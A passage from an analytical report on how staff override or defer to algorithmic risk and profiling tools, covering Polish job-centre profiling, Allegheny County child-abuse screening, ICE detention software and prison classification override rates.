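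A single answer could change the profile. Suppose a jobseeker has 62 points, including 7 for replying that the job centre should find the work. If the counsellor instead ticks "I have a chance of finding work, but I need support", which scores 0, the total falls to 55 and the software recommends profile II instead of profile III. The counsellor accepts the recommendation, and no override appears in the log. The ministry kept the points secret from the public, but a counsellor who had done hundreds of interviews probably had a fair idea of which answers led to profile III.

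Being able to adjust the answers changes how friction affects decisions. Under the housing office rule, a reviewer overrides the tool when 2p − 1 > c. If adjusting an answer takes only effort b, which is less than c, the reviewer will depart from the tool whenever 2p − 1 > b, and will do so by adjusting answers. Raising c further then has no effect on the decisions, because nobody is using the recorded route. Unlike the nurses' overrides at the medicine cabinets, these departures leave no record, because an adjusted answer looks like any other.

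The low recorded override rate may therefore overstate how far counsellors deferred to the tool. Nobody has measured how often they steered the answers, but if they did so in, for example, one interview in 20, they would have departed from the tool's unadjusted result in about 5.6% of cases, nearly ten times the recorded rate. Hidden disagreement also doesn't necessarily make for good review. The counsellor who wanted every homeless person in profile III was overruling the score, but this cut those people off from most of the help.

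According to Flaszyńska, the questionnaire began to circulate online, and some unemployed people also adjusted their answers to get into profile III, so that the job centre would lose interest in them. When a counsellor suspected this and changed an answer, the changed answer might have been more accurate than the one the person gave, but it still would not have been counted as an override.

### Abolition and the European regulator's reading

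Parliament abolished profiling by an act of 26 April 2019, and job centres stopped setting profiles that June. Flaszyńska attributes the decision mainly to the ministry's evaluation and to a constitutional court judgment of 6 June 2018. The court found some of the profiling rules unconstitutional because the government had specified the personal data for profiling in a ministerial regulation instead of a statute. The ombudsman, the data protection inspector and the state audit office had also criticised the tool. Auditors found that people misunderstood some of the questions, which could lead to the wrong profile, and they considered the exclusion of people in profile III discriminatory.

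Replacing the system removed much of the need for overrides, although their rarity was not among the main reasons for the change. Job centres may now offer any form of help to anyone, and the questionnaire remains only as an optional aid. Counsellors can type answers as well as tick boxes, so they can record that someone is homeless.

In 2025 the EDPS used the example of the Polish tool to challenge the assumption that people who supervise an automated system have suitable means of overriding it. It mentioned workload, training and the managers' bans, and added that the way the software presented its results made them hard to assess. It concluded that the counsellors were "functionally unable" to monitor the system and intervene meaningfully.

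That is somewhat too strong, since nearly half of the counsellors had overridden the tool at least once and others influenced its results through the answers. The example also leaves out the typed justification and the on-screen warning, the parts of the procedure most clearly aimed at overrides. Elsewhere in the paper, the EDPS mentions that operators might have to explain why they reject an output, but does not discuss whether requiring reasons only for rejections could discourage them from rejecting outputs.

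The EDPS's advice on working conditions fits the Polish evidence better. It wants organisations to give reviewers enough time, and it argues that reviewers can exercise their authority only if they do not fear consequences for overriding. It also suggests asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the system's recommendation.

In Poland, this last measure would have revealed some disagreements that never became overrides. But counsellors supplied most of the tool's data, and could have chosen answers that produced the profile they had already written down. The tool would then have appeared to confirm their judgement independently.

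The EDPS also suggested having two people assess the same case without seeing each other's decision, which would have been a better test. A second counsellor could have interviewed a sample of the same people, and the ministry could have compared the ticked answers as well as the profiles. At 5.2 minutes each, 200 repeat interviews would have taken about 17 hours.

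## Child abuse hotlines in Allegheny County: supervisor sign-off without blind acceptance

Between August 2016 and December 2017, staff at the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode about a third of the investigations that their software set as the default. A supervisor had to approve each override. Counsellors in Polish job centres had to type a justification, which sounds like a smaller obstacle, but they changed fewer than one result in a hundred. Because of a fault, the Allegheny software also displayed wrong scores during this period, so researchers could check whether staff had noticed the tool's mistakes.

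### From a phone call to an investigation

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every allegation of child abuse. Most reports allege neglect instead, and the county can choose whether to investigate those. A call screener at the hotline either screens a report in, which sends an investigator to the family's home, or screens it out.

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how the county screens hotline reports. The screener reads the allegation and looks up the family in a county database that covers earlier reports, foster placements, arrests and dealings with other public services. The screener then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built for the county, and proposes a decision to a supervisor, who has the final say.

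Before the county began using the tool in August 2016, screeners had the same data but little guidance on how to use it. According to Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, staff screened out 27% of the highest-risk cases and screened in 48% of the lowest-risk ones.

Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018) describes the first version of the tool, which made two predictions for each child from more than 100 pieces of data. It predicted the risk that the child would end up in care outside the home within two years if the county investigated, and the risk of a new report within two years if it did not. The software turned each prediction into a score from 1 to 20, and the screener saw only the highest score for any child in the report.

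The software flagged a report as a "mandatory screen-in" if any child scored 18 or more for removal from the home. Despite the name, staff could still screen the report out if the supervisor approved. A score without this flag was not a recommendation, so an override here means a decision not to investigate a flagged report.

The county rebuilt the model in November 2018, and it now predicts only removal. For the highest scores, the screener sees a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead of a number, and the default is to investigate. Under a "Low Risk Protocol", the default is to screen out the report when the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven. Supervisors override these defaults "regularly", according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a report by the county's Department of Human Services. Screening out a high-risk report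 still needs the supervisor's explicit approval, while investigating a low-risk one does not.

This sign-off probably takes less extra time than it seems to. A supervisor reviews the screener's proposal in every case, flagged or not, so an override doesn't send the file to anyone new. Accepting the default also leaves the county less capacity to investigate other families, because an investigation can last up to 60 days and the county can carry out only so many. In the housing office, by contrast, clicking "accept" just closed the file.

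The personal risk to screeners is harder to judge. They don't normally learn what happened to a family, but they may hear if a child they screened out dies or nearly dies. The conversation would presumably be worse for a screener who had overridden a flag, and McLaughlin and Spiess modelled this kind of penalty.

### How often staff overrode the flag

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) covers decisions from January 2015 to December 2017. It excludes reports on families already under investigation and reports that the law required the county to investigate. The table gives the paper's figures for the period after the tool's launch.

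| What the screener saw | Investigated | Not investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Flag for default investigation | 66% | 34% |
| Flag displayed by mistake | 57% | 43% |
| Score of 11–15, lower than it should have been | almost 60% | just over 40% |
| Other scores of 11–15 | around 30% | around 70% |
| Lowest scores | around 30% | around 70% |

Only the first two rows contain overrides, at rates of 34% and 43%. The software had no default for the other scores, so investigating a family with a score of 3 was not an override, even if the decision looked surprising.

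The tool did change which families staff investigated. Among reports that would have qualified for a flag, the county investigated 58% before the launch and 71% afterwards. The overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%, presumably because the number of investigators hadn't changed.

### How the fault arose

The software was supposed to fetch a family's history from the county's databases when the screener ran the tool, but some queries wrongly returned zero. If a family had six earlier reports and the query returned none, the model would calculate a score for a family with no history, and the screener might see a score of 12 instead of 18. The screener could still open the database and find the six reports.

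To recover the correct scores, the researchers recalculated the model's inputs from the records and ran the model again. They compared each recomputed score with the displayed score. Some differences were unrelated to the fault, because details such as the alleged perpetrator's identity can change after a call.

The same three researchers (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova) later published a count of the errors in a longer analysis, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Of 10,946 reports after the launch, only 22% displayed exactly the recomputed score, while 53% displayed a score that was too low and 24% one that was too high. Most errors were small, with only 10% of cases off by more than five points. Rittenhouse and colleagues say the fault affected a small fraction of reports, which seems accurate only if small errors are excluded.

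The effect on the flags was much larger. The software should have flagged 2,849 reports but flagged only 891 of them, and it flagged another 41 by mistake. So staff needed a supervisor's explicit approval to screen out 932 reports, about a third as many as the county had intended.

### A test that nobody planned

Tao and colleagues tested for rubber-stamping by planting flawed suggestions and checking whether students accepted them as readily as sound ones. No agency could ethically plant false scores in real reports of child neglect, but the fault introduced them by accident, and the screeners didn't know their decisions would serve as a test.

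De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, for displayed scores of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of the families whose scores were too low and around 30% of the rest. If screeners had simply followed the display, reports with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of investigation, whatever the correct score was. When a report should have had a flag, staff were about equally likely to investigate it at any displayed score, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

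These extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. When staff investigated families whose displayed score of 11 to 15 was too low, more than half of the cases led to services, compared with 15% for other families with those scores. The investigators who decided on services had not seen the score, so they weren't just agreeing with the tool.

The evidence about sign-off itself is weaker, because screeners need special approval to reject a flag but not to investigate a family with a misleadingly low score. So only mistaken flags test whether staff will go to a supervisor to reject a bad recommendation. Screeners rejected 43% of mistaken flags, compared with 34% of all flags. This gap of 9 percentage points is smaller than the 16-point gap among Tao's students who gave no reasons.

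It may also be partly due to chance. If the 43% is based on about 41 reports, as in the longer analysis, its margin of error is roughly 15 percentage points either way.

Fogliato and colleagues also compared reports flagged by mistake with similar reports that had no flag. After adjusting for the month, the screener and the type of allegation, they found that the odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high with a mistaken flag, though this result narrowly missed their threshold for statistical significance. When staff did investigate the mistakenly flagged families, they were less likely to find grounds for services or for reopening an old case. Together, these results suggest that the mistaken flags led to some needless investigations.

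The two comparisons are compatible because staff could be better than chance at spotting a mistaken flag and still investigate many families they would otherwise have left alone. Moderate friction had the same effect in the housing office, where it stopped staff from overriding when they were unsure but not when they were confident.

The study can't isolate the effect of the sign-off, because a flag marked the risk as high, made investigation the default and required a supervisor's approval at the same time. The fault also did not affect scores at random. Families whose scores were too low may have differed from the others in ways that the recomputed score did not capture, and neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce the fault to check.

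A screener may also have been right to override an accurate flag, for instance because another agency was already helping the family. The 34% therefore includes both good and bad overrides, in unknown proportions.

Rittenhouse and colleagues come closer to measuring whether the default helped. They looked at reports that staff screened out but that were followed by a child entering foster care within six months. After the county introduced the tool, these apparent misses became rarer among high-risk reports. Investigations of high-risk families that led to no foster placement became more common, as expected if staff investigate more of these families, but a smaller share ended with no confirmed allegation. So at least some of the screen-outs that the default discouraged had been mistakes.

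Results for the rebuilt tool are less favourable. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) reports a substantial rise in investigations of children under the High Risk Protocol. Children investigated for neglect had higher average scores than before, but the share for whom the county opened a case fell by 8 percentage points. The department attributes at least part of this fall to other policy changes, because the share also fell for abuse reports, which the county screens without the tool.

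### Meetings about override figures

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed hotline staff and watched them at work. Workers described pressure to keep overrides down and said that override figures came up in meetings. County officials said in an Associated Press report carried by Medical Xpress (2022) that social workers could always override the tool.

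Both statements can be true, because a worker can have the power to override and still expect trouble for using it often. The interviews are also compatible with the wrong-score study. One reason is that the pressure may have grown between the two. The wrong-score data end in December 2017, and the interviews were published more than four years later, after the county had rebuilt the tool.

But the wrong-score study could have produced the same pattern even if staff were already under pressure in 2017. Suppose that without pressure, staff would have overridden 60% of mistaken flags and 50% of correct ones, and that pressure cut these rates to 43% and 34%. The gap would barely change, from 10 points to 9, so staff would seem about as good at telling mistaken flags from correct ones. But they would accept 57% of mistaken flags instead of 40%. A gap between the rates shows that staff are using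 their judgement, but it doesn't measure how many overrides the pressure prevented.

Pressure to limit the monthly number of overrides also works differently from a burden on each case. A screener who expects questions about the monthly total can still override freely when a case is obvious, and will probably give up doubtful overrides first. As in the housing office, whether that does harm depends on how often the doubtful overrides would have been right.

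When staff override a third of the defaults, a county has good reason to ask whether the flag or the staff are wrong, and it could review a sample of the files to find out. If managers mention only the percentage at the meetings, staff learn that overriding counts against them but not which overrides were mistakes. Discussing needless investigations that followed from accepting the flag would also give staff some reason to question it before they accept it.

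### Caseworkers in Colorado who saw the score last

Caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, could override a similar score with almost no extra steps, and they largely ignored it when it differed from their own judgment. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed 41 team meetings covering 207 reports of suspected maltreatment. The county had randomly assigned which teams saw the score, so it was available for only some of these reports.

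The teams read the family's history and the new report, discussed the case and reached a provisional decision before those with access looked at the score. The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted removal from the home within two years. The tool had no default, and the county had told caseworkers that no score required a particular action. Caseworkers didn't need a signature to disagree with the score, though in one meeting they worried that a supervisor would later reverse a screen-out "because of the score".

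Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision, both times from screening out to following up. In one, the team had doubts about a child's cuts and then saw a score of 16. In the other, which involved an allegation of sexual abuse, the score was 20. The researchers found no statistically significant link between scores and decisions in the transcripts.

Caseworkers therefore didn't accept the score blindly, but they didn't always review it well. They accepted it without criticism when it matched their view and looked for faults in the tool when it didn't. Some of their objections were sound, such as that the score didn't reflect the injury in the latest report. They also made some wrong assumptions about the tool. For example, one caseworker expected a high score because of a parent's criminal history, which the tool did not use.

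Screening out a family with a high score isn't necessarily a mistake, either. Even at a score of 20, the predicted chance of removal was 35%, so about 65 in 100 such children would stay at home.

A score may not need a default and a sign-off to have an effect. Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) ran a randomised trial of 4,681 families in which some screening teams had access to a score without any default. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that access to the score reduced hospital visits for child injuries. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*) ran a trial with supervisors of investigations in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw the score arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell.

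### Why the sign-off did not stop overrides

The best-supported explanation for why Allegheny's screeners kept using their own judgement is that they had separate information. They had the call, which the model never used, and could look up the family's history in the database, where it was still correct. IPIC officials at the Home Office are in a weaker position, because an error in someone's record may also affect the recommendation based on it. Allegheny's screeners would have had the same problem if the fault had been in the database rather than in the queries, although the caller might still have told them something that didn't fit the record.

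De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that training also helped, because many screeners had learned to decide without a score. If so, people hired after 2016 might do worse. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a follow-up on the same fault, found no evidence that more experienced workers compensated better for the errors. That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show how a workforce would perform if nobody in it had ever worked without the tool.

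Discussion probably helps too, but the evidence for it comes mainly from Colorado. Teams there spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, more than twice as long as a Polish profiling interview, and had to explain their view to colleagues before anyone saw a score. Allegheny's procedure is similar but involves only one screener and one supervisor, and the score appears after the screener has read the file. The Colorado teams also show a drawback of discussion, which is that people who have just agreed on an answer may be slow to change it.

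The effect of a sign-off depends on what the supervisor knows about the case. Suppose screeners want to override 60 of 100 mistaken flags and 30 of 100 correct ones. A supervisor who knows the cases might approve 50 of the 60 good overrides and only 10 of the 30 bad ones, so most of the rejected overrides would be bad. A supervisor who knows little about the cases and dislikes overrides might approve 30 of the good ones and 15 of the bad ones, rejecting both at the same rate.

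Allegheny's supervisors seem closer to the first kind, since they review every proposal from the hotline and can ask the screener about the call. Nobody has compared this arrangement with a more distant sign-off, such as one in an immigration enforcement agency. Even a supervisor who knows the case well could start acting like the second kind if managers ask only how many overrides the office made that month.

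## Immigration detention in the United States: supervisor sign-off and a missing option

Immigration officers in the United States must explain in writing why they disagree with their detention software, and a supervisor makes the final decision in every case. Before June 2017, officers overrode well over half of its recommendations to release someone but almost none of its recommendations to detain. The procedure was the same for both kinds of recommendation, so it can't by itself explain the difference.

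Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used software called the Risk Classification Assessment nationwide since January 2013. ICE detains people while the government tries to deport them. This is civil detention, not punishment for a crime, and the Supreme Court accepts two reasons for it: to make sure people appear for their hearings or removal, and to protect the public.

### From score to final decision

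Koulish and Evans (2021), in *Punishing with Impunity*, describe how the tool works. It combines database records with interview answers and gives each person points for public safety risk, based on criminal history, and for flight risk, the chance of absconding. Each total becomes a low, medium or high rating, and a grid turns the two ratings into a recommendation. The tool originally had four possible outputs: release, detention with the option of paying a bond to get out, detention without bond, and "supervisor to determine", which made no recommendation.

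The officer then agrees or disagrees with the recommendation, and has to give reasons only for disagreeing. A supervisor reads the recommendation and the officer's comments and makes the final decision, so the officer's disagreement, which researchers call dissent, takes effect only if the supervisor accepts it. As in Allegheny County, the supervisor sees every case, whether or not the officer disagrees.

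The law often requires detention. About 18% of cases in the national records fell under a statute that mandates it for people with certain criminal records. The tool recommends detention without bond for these people and for people in fast-track removal, whatever their risk.

### Dissent from 2012 to 2016

Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, analysed 1.4 million records from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the tool. The scoring rules were fixed within each version, so any change in dissent within a version must have come from the officers or the mix of cases. Under one early version, officers' dissent rate fell from 30% to just over 15% in the year after the 2012 presidential election. Under the last version studied, it rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached.

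The fall may mean that officers got used to the tool, as Koulish and Calvo suggest, or that they got tired of writing explanations. Having to write explanations doesn't account for the later rise, because officers had to do so throughout.

Officers also dissented much more when the tool rated someone a low risk to public safety.

| Version | Dissent when public safety risk was low | Dissent when it was high |
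|---|---|---|
| 2.3 (from 2012) | 32.6% | 17.8% |
| 6.3 (2015–16) | 20.3% | 1.7% |

Koulish and Calvo attribute part of this gap to differences between the cases, such as flight risk and the office's caseload. They call the rest "punitive bias", which grew from 4.7 percentage points in the earlier version to 9.9 in the later one. That label is a little too strong, because the remainder also includes the effects of anything about a case that the data don't record. ICE never tested the ratings against how many people absconded or committed crimes. If the tool rated too many people as low risk, officers were right to dissent from those ratings more often.

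This defence doesn't explain the rise in dissent in September 2016. On Monday 26 September, the officers' union announced its endorsement of Donald Trump for president. Officers dissented from 26% of low-risk ratings over the 44 days around the announcement, but from 43.5% on the Tuesday after it and 53.1% on the Wednesday. It is very unlikely that the people arrested that week had become twice as dangerous. Two days is a short period, but the rise suggests that having to write an explanation did little to restrain officers who wanted to disagree. Koulish and Calvo think that recording dissent may even have given officers a way to express their politics.

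### Changing the tool to match its users

ICE judged the tool by how rarely staff overrode it. In January 2014 the agency told its field offices it was changing the scoring, partly to achieve "a decrease in the number of times supervisors need to override" recommendations.

One way to achieve this was to make low ratings harder to get. Take someone with a low flight risk and two ordinary traffic offences in the past five years. Each offence counted for 2 points, which made 4 in total. In 2013, a total of 4 was still a low public safety risk, and the tool recommended release. From January 2014 the low band ended at 3, so the same record became a medium risk and the tool left the decision to a supervisor. (A year later ICE stopped counting most traffic offences, which would have brought the release recommendation back.)

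Other edits made release more likely. The tool had previously referred people with a low public safety risk and a medium flight risk to a supervisor, but in 2014 it began recommending their release. In February 2015, however, ICE removed the bond recommendation and made flight risk depend mostly on the date of arrival. Entering without permission after January 2014 added 14 points, and 9 were enough for a high rating. No amount of family or property in the United States could bring the total back below 9.

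Koulish and Evans removed duplicate, incomplete and unrelated records from the 1.4 million, which left about 455,000 decisions on detention or release.

| Final decision | Released | Detained, bond available | Detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2012 to December 2013 | 10.4% | 16.4% | 73.2% |
| January 2014 to February 2015 | 8.0% | 14.2% | 77.8% |
| February 2015 to October 2016 | 5.7% | 2.7% | 91.5% |

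The table doesn't isolate the effect of the edits, because ICE was also changing whom it arrested. Also, not all of these detentions followed a recommendation to detain. In the last period, the grid would have recommended detention without bond in about 66,000 cases and left about 87,000 to a supervisor, yet ICE detained more than 146,000 people without bond. The law required some of those extra detentions. In many others, the tool made no recommendation and a supervisor chose detention, which would not count as a disagreement in any override rate.

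Judging a tool by its override rate is circular. Suppose the tool recommends release for 100 people and staff detain 60 of them anyway, an override rate of 60%. If the designers switch the recommendation to detention and staff decide every case as before, the override rate drops to 40%. It drops further if some staff who would have released people follow the new recommendation instead. The tool will seem to have improved even if all 100 people were safe to release.

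Overrides can be a good reason to change a tool. If officers keep rejecting a recommendation because it ignores something important, the designers should find out what that is. But they need evidence from outside the override log, such as how many released people missed their hearings, to tell whether the tool or the staff were wrong.

### The end of the release recommendation

ICE went further on 5 June 2017, when it changed the tool so that it no longer recommended release for anyone. In New York, staff had been rejecting most of its release recommendations for months. Koulish and Evans (2020) report in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* that supervisors there overrode about 15% of recommendations for people with a low public safety risk in February 2017 and almost 40% in May. The rate fell as soon as ICE introduced the new version.

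*Declaration of David Hausman* (Hausman 2020), a statement for a court case about detention in New York, shows the same conflict among people whom the tool rated low on both risks. Even if ICE released only people with a release recommendation, staff must have overridden at least the following shares.

| Year | Release recommended | Released | Minimum override rate, towards detention |
|---|---|---|---|
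| 2014 | 234 | 179 | 24% |
| 2015 | 79 | 29 | 63% |
| 2016 | 82 | 47 | 43% |
| 2017 | 148 | 33 | 78% |

All 148 recommendations from 2017 were made before the change in June. Koulish and Evans conclude that officers' dissent "trained" the algorithm, and the timing is consistent with that. But President Trump took office in January, and in February the homeland security secretary told officers to treat all immigration violations alike. This new policy could have caused both the overrides and the June change.

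*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) measures the effect of the edit. Like Mummolo's study of the New York police order, it looks for a jump on the date of the change, a method Hausman calls a regression discontinuity in time. A gradual shift in officers' attitudes during the spring of 2017 would not produce a jump on 5 June.

Releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Officers had almost never overridden a detention recommendation before the change, and they did so only slightly more often afterwards, even though the tool now recommended detention in more than 90% of cases. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered release against the recommendation.

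On the same day, ICE made another change, which cut by two-thirds the share of cases that the tool left to supervisors. The following made-up figures for 1,000 cases are consistent with Hausman's results.

| What the tool recommended | Cases before | Released | Cases after | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 60 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing (supervisor decides) | 270 | 76 | 90 | 25 |
| Detention | 670 | 0 | 910 | 25 |
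| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 50 |

In this example, the cut in referrals removes 51 releases and the loss of the release recommendation removes only 24, while officers add back 25 by overriding more detention recommendations. The real split could be quite different. Hausman also cannot separate the effect of the new recommendations from that of changes to the flight-risk scores, so the halving of releases is the combined effect of all the changes.

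A missing option can matter a lot even when the tool doesn't recommend detention. In New York, the tool rated 233 people as low on both risks in 2018 and the first nine months of 2019. It made no recommendation for 206 of them and left the decision to a supervisor. ICE detained 225 of the 233 without bond, so most of these detentions neither followed nor overrode a recommendation. A few years earlier, a supervisor would usually have had to reject a release recommendation to detain such a person.

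Similarly, the British tag-review tool could not recommend ending monitoring. ICE's change is more informative because its tool could recommend release until ICE removed that option on a known date.

### Why officers overrode in only one direction

Having to write an explanation does not appear to have been the main obstacle to overriding detention recommendations. Overriding a release recommendation took the same effort, yet officers did so even more readily than Kentucky judges overrode recommendations of lenient bail.

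ICE officers may have had no legal choice but to follow some of the detention recommendations, which would help explain why they so rarely overrode them. Hausman attributes the low override rate to officers lacking the independence of judges, who override detention recommendations fairly often. In one bail study that Hausman cites, judges overrode more than half.

An officer who answers to a supervisor may find it harder to dissent in one direction than in the other. In the housing office rule, 2p − 1 > c, suppose the effort of writing an explanation contributes 0.1 to c either way, and arguing for release adds 0.8 for blame or friction with the supervisor. The officer would then argue for detention when more than 55% sure that a release recommendation was wrong, but for release only when more than 95% sure that a detention recommendation was wrong.

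Officers may also have preferred detention. Some of them had sued the Obama administration in 2012 over its more lenient enforcement policies. Hausman's finding about supervisors gives some support to the first explanation, because after June 2017 an officer who argued for release was more likely to do the paperwork for nothing. But both explanations could be true, and the records can't show how much each contributed.

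### Releases against advice, and their written reasons

The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general later audited ICE's use of the tool in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* summarises the June 2024 audit. ICE released 11,754 of the 339,478 people whom the tool recommended detaining, an override rate of about 3%. The auditors sampled 266 of these people's records and found that 190 (71%) did not adequately justify the release.

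If the sample is representative, about 8,400 of the releases had inadequate written reasons. An explanation that nobody checks takes little effort to write, so the requirement to write one can't explain why overrides stayed at 3%. The office that had overseen the tool closed in January 2017, and ICE had not given the job to anyone else.

A poorly explained release may still have been justified, for example because the person was too ill to hold or the detention centre was full. The risk ratings don't show whether the releases were justified either. Of the people released against the recommendation, 11,608 were rated a high flight risk but only 328 were rated a high public safety risk. If ICE was still using its 2015 scoring, a high flight risk rating could mean little more than that the person had arrived recently.

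HSToday's summary describes a check of the reasons for release but no similar check of detentions, so it seems that only lenient decisions were checked, as in the British tag reviews.

Many officers didn't use the tool at all. In fiscal 2023 ICE failed to assess 33% of the people it detained, down from 43% the year before. New York and Newark assessed everyone, while Denver assessed about a quarter. Officers in areas with low rates, such as Houston, told the auditors that each field office could "do things their way". Officers who skip the assessment avoid both the recommendation and the written reason, and these cases aren't counted in the 3%.

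### Permission to arrest in 2021

For much of 2021, ICE also required approval for certain arrests, a rule that worked like a supervisor sign-off but involved no software. A memo of 18 February 2021 told officers to focus on people who posed a threat to national security, border security or public safety. To arrest anyone else, an officer had to write a justification and get permission in advance.

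ICE approved 89.5% of enforcement actions outside the priorities, according to The Intercept's *ICE Disobeyed Biden's Order to Drop Trump's Blanket Deportation Policy*. That figure comes from a 2023 report by the American Immigration Council, an advocacy group, which concluded that the process had served "largely as a rubber stamp". According to the group's *New Data Analysis Reveals ICE's Enforcement Activities Contradicted Biden Administration's Prioritization Guidelines* (2023), the council used freedom of information requests to get ICE's records of 23,570 actions outside the priorities between February and November 2021. These actions included arrests, deportations and requests for local jails to hold people.

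The Washington Times (2021) reported that ICE had already given a figure of about 90% in a court filing in Texas. The two figures agree, but both come from ICE's records, so neither independently confirms the other. ICE also offered a different explanation, that "pre-vetting" had removed weak cases before they became official requests.

A 90% approval rate fits either account. If officers consider 100 arrests outside the priorities and ask permission for all of them, and supervisors refuse 10, then 90 go ahead. If officers instead drop 50 because the justification would be too weak or too much trouble, and supervisors refuse 5 of the rest, only 45 go ahead. The approval rate is 90% in both cases, but in the second the rule has stopped 55 of the 100 arrests.

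ICE's arrests inside the country fell to about 72,000 in fiscal 2021, less than half the 2018 total, according to Migration Policy Institute's *Biden Immigration Enforcement Priorities Emphasize a Multi-Dimensional View of Migrants*. The drop makes selective requests more plausible, but the pandemic and the priorities themselves must also have reduced arrests, and the fiscal 2021 total includes more than four months before the memo.

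The best evidence for rubber-stamping is that officers acted before asking for permission in 11% of the cases reviewed. A supervisor who receives a request after the arrest can do little to prevent harm. But these cases can't explain the high approval rate. If they made up 11% of the requests and supervisors approved every one, the approval rate for the others would still have been about 88%.

ICE said a typical request took an hour and nine minutes to authorise, but that figure doesn't show how long a supervisor spent reading it. The approval rate would be more informative if independent reviewers had judged a sample of requests without knowing the outcome. They would also have needed a record of the cases that officers dropped before submitting a request, which pre-vetting seems to have kept out of the official count.

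ICE supervisors approved about nine in ten official requests to be stricter than the priorities, whereas in 2017 they had become more likely to overrule officers who wanted to be more lenient than the tool. The comparison is loose because the decisions and years were different. Sign-off also didn't always favour strictness. According to the same court filing, when field offices refused to release someone or delay a deportation, headquarters overruled them in about one case in five.

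### The tool and detention policy in 2026

The government replaced the February memo with new priorities in the autumn of 2021 and dropped much of the data collection that had made the approval rate public. The second Trump administration withdrew the priorities in January 2025.

ICE agreed to both of the inspector general's recommendations on the risk tool. The inspector general has closed the recommendation to create a formal policy on using the tool and justifying decisions, but lists as open the recommendation to put an office in charge of the tool.

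Changes in how the law is interpreted may matter more than either. In July 2025 ICE began treating almost everyone who had entered the country without permission as subject to mandatory detention, even people who had lived there for decades. The Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the Justice Department, adopted that reading in September 2025 in *Matter of Yajure Hurtado*. Many federal judges rejected it, and by early 2026 federal appeals courts were divided.

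Under the rules that Koulish and Evans describe, the tool recommends detention without bond whenever it treats detention as mandatory, whatever the person's risk. If ICE still runs the tool that way, an officer who thinks someone with a low risk rating should go home would now have to go against the agency's reading of the law as well as the tool's recommendation, even with a well-written reason in the comment box.

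## Parole, probation and prison classification: written reasons and expected override rates

ICE judged its detention software partly by how rarely staff overrode it. Guidance for American prisons warns that staff can also override too seldom. In *Objective Prison Classification*, a guide for the federal National Institute of Corrections, Hardyman and Austin (2021) expect staff to override 5% to 15% of the custody levels that a scoring form produces. About half of those overrides should raise the level and half lower it.

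Custody levels, which run from minimum to maximum, determine what kind of prison a person goes to and how closely staff supervise them there. Staff score new arrivals on their conviction, criminal record and any past escapes, and later rescore them mainly on their conduct in prison. The range covers discretionary overrides, in which staff use their own judgement, and leaves out those that policy requires.

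### Why a rate can be too low

The range has an upper limit, according to Hardyman and Austin, because overrides can undermine the consistency that the form is meant to provide, and a high rate is one of the signs that an agency should re-examine its system. It has a lower limit because staff who rarely override "may not be exercising their professional judgment", which leaves some people at the wrong level.

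Whether 5% to 15% is the right range for overrides depends on how often the form is wrong. If it is wrong for 20 people in 1,000, staff who reach the 5% floor make 50 overrides, at least 30 of which replace a correct level. If it is wrong for 250 in 1,000, staff who stop at the 15% ceiling leave at least 100 errors in place.

Some overrides may also correct a colleague's scoring. Hardyman and Austin suggest having several staff rescore a sample of cases, and they call a system reliable if staff agree on the custody level in at least 90% of them. A system can therefore count as reliable even if staff disagree on one case in ten, the same rate as the middle of the override range.

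### Ceilings for juvenile detention and probation

Other corrections guidance sets only a maximum override rate. The Annie E. Casey Foundation's *Juvenile Detention Risk Assessment* (2006) covers the forms that staff use when police bring a child to a detention centre. The form adds up points and recommends release, detention or something in between, such as home confinement. The guide focuses mainly on "detain overrides", in which staff lock up a child whose score was too low for detention.

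The guide reports that the National Council on Crime and Delinquency, a research organisation, proposed a maximum override rate of 15%. The foundation's advisers have generally aimed for a maximum of 15–20%, and the guide treats any rate above 25% as a sign that the system needs immediate repairs. Rates for new forms often start above 50%. There is no minimum rate, since the purpose of the reform is to keep low-risk children out of detention.

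These limits apply only to children who qualify for release or an alternative. If staff screen 200 children, 100 qualify, and staff detain 30 of those 100, the rate is 30%. Dividing by all 200 would understate the rate as 15%.

In Nebraska, 578 of the 1,191 young people detained between September 2013 and August 2014 had scored for release, according to the advocacy group Voices for Children. That is 49% of those detained, but an override rate is the share of those who scored for release but were detained. That rate would have been below the 25% warning level only if staff had released more than 1,734 others who qualified.

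Federal probation policy has no number at all, and says only that overrides should be "relatively rare". Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, found only suggestions from the developers of risk tools, who put the maximum at 10%, or perhaps 2–3%. (Bank supervisors have their own version of such limits.)

### The override form and automatic overrides

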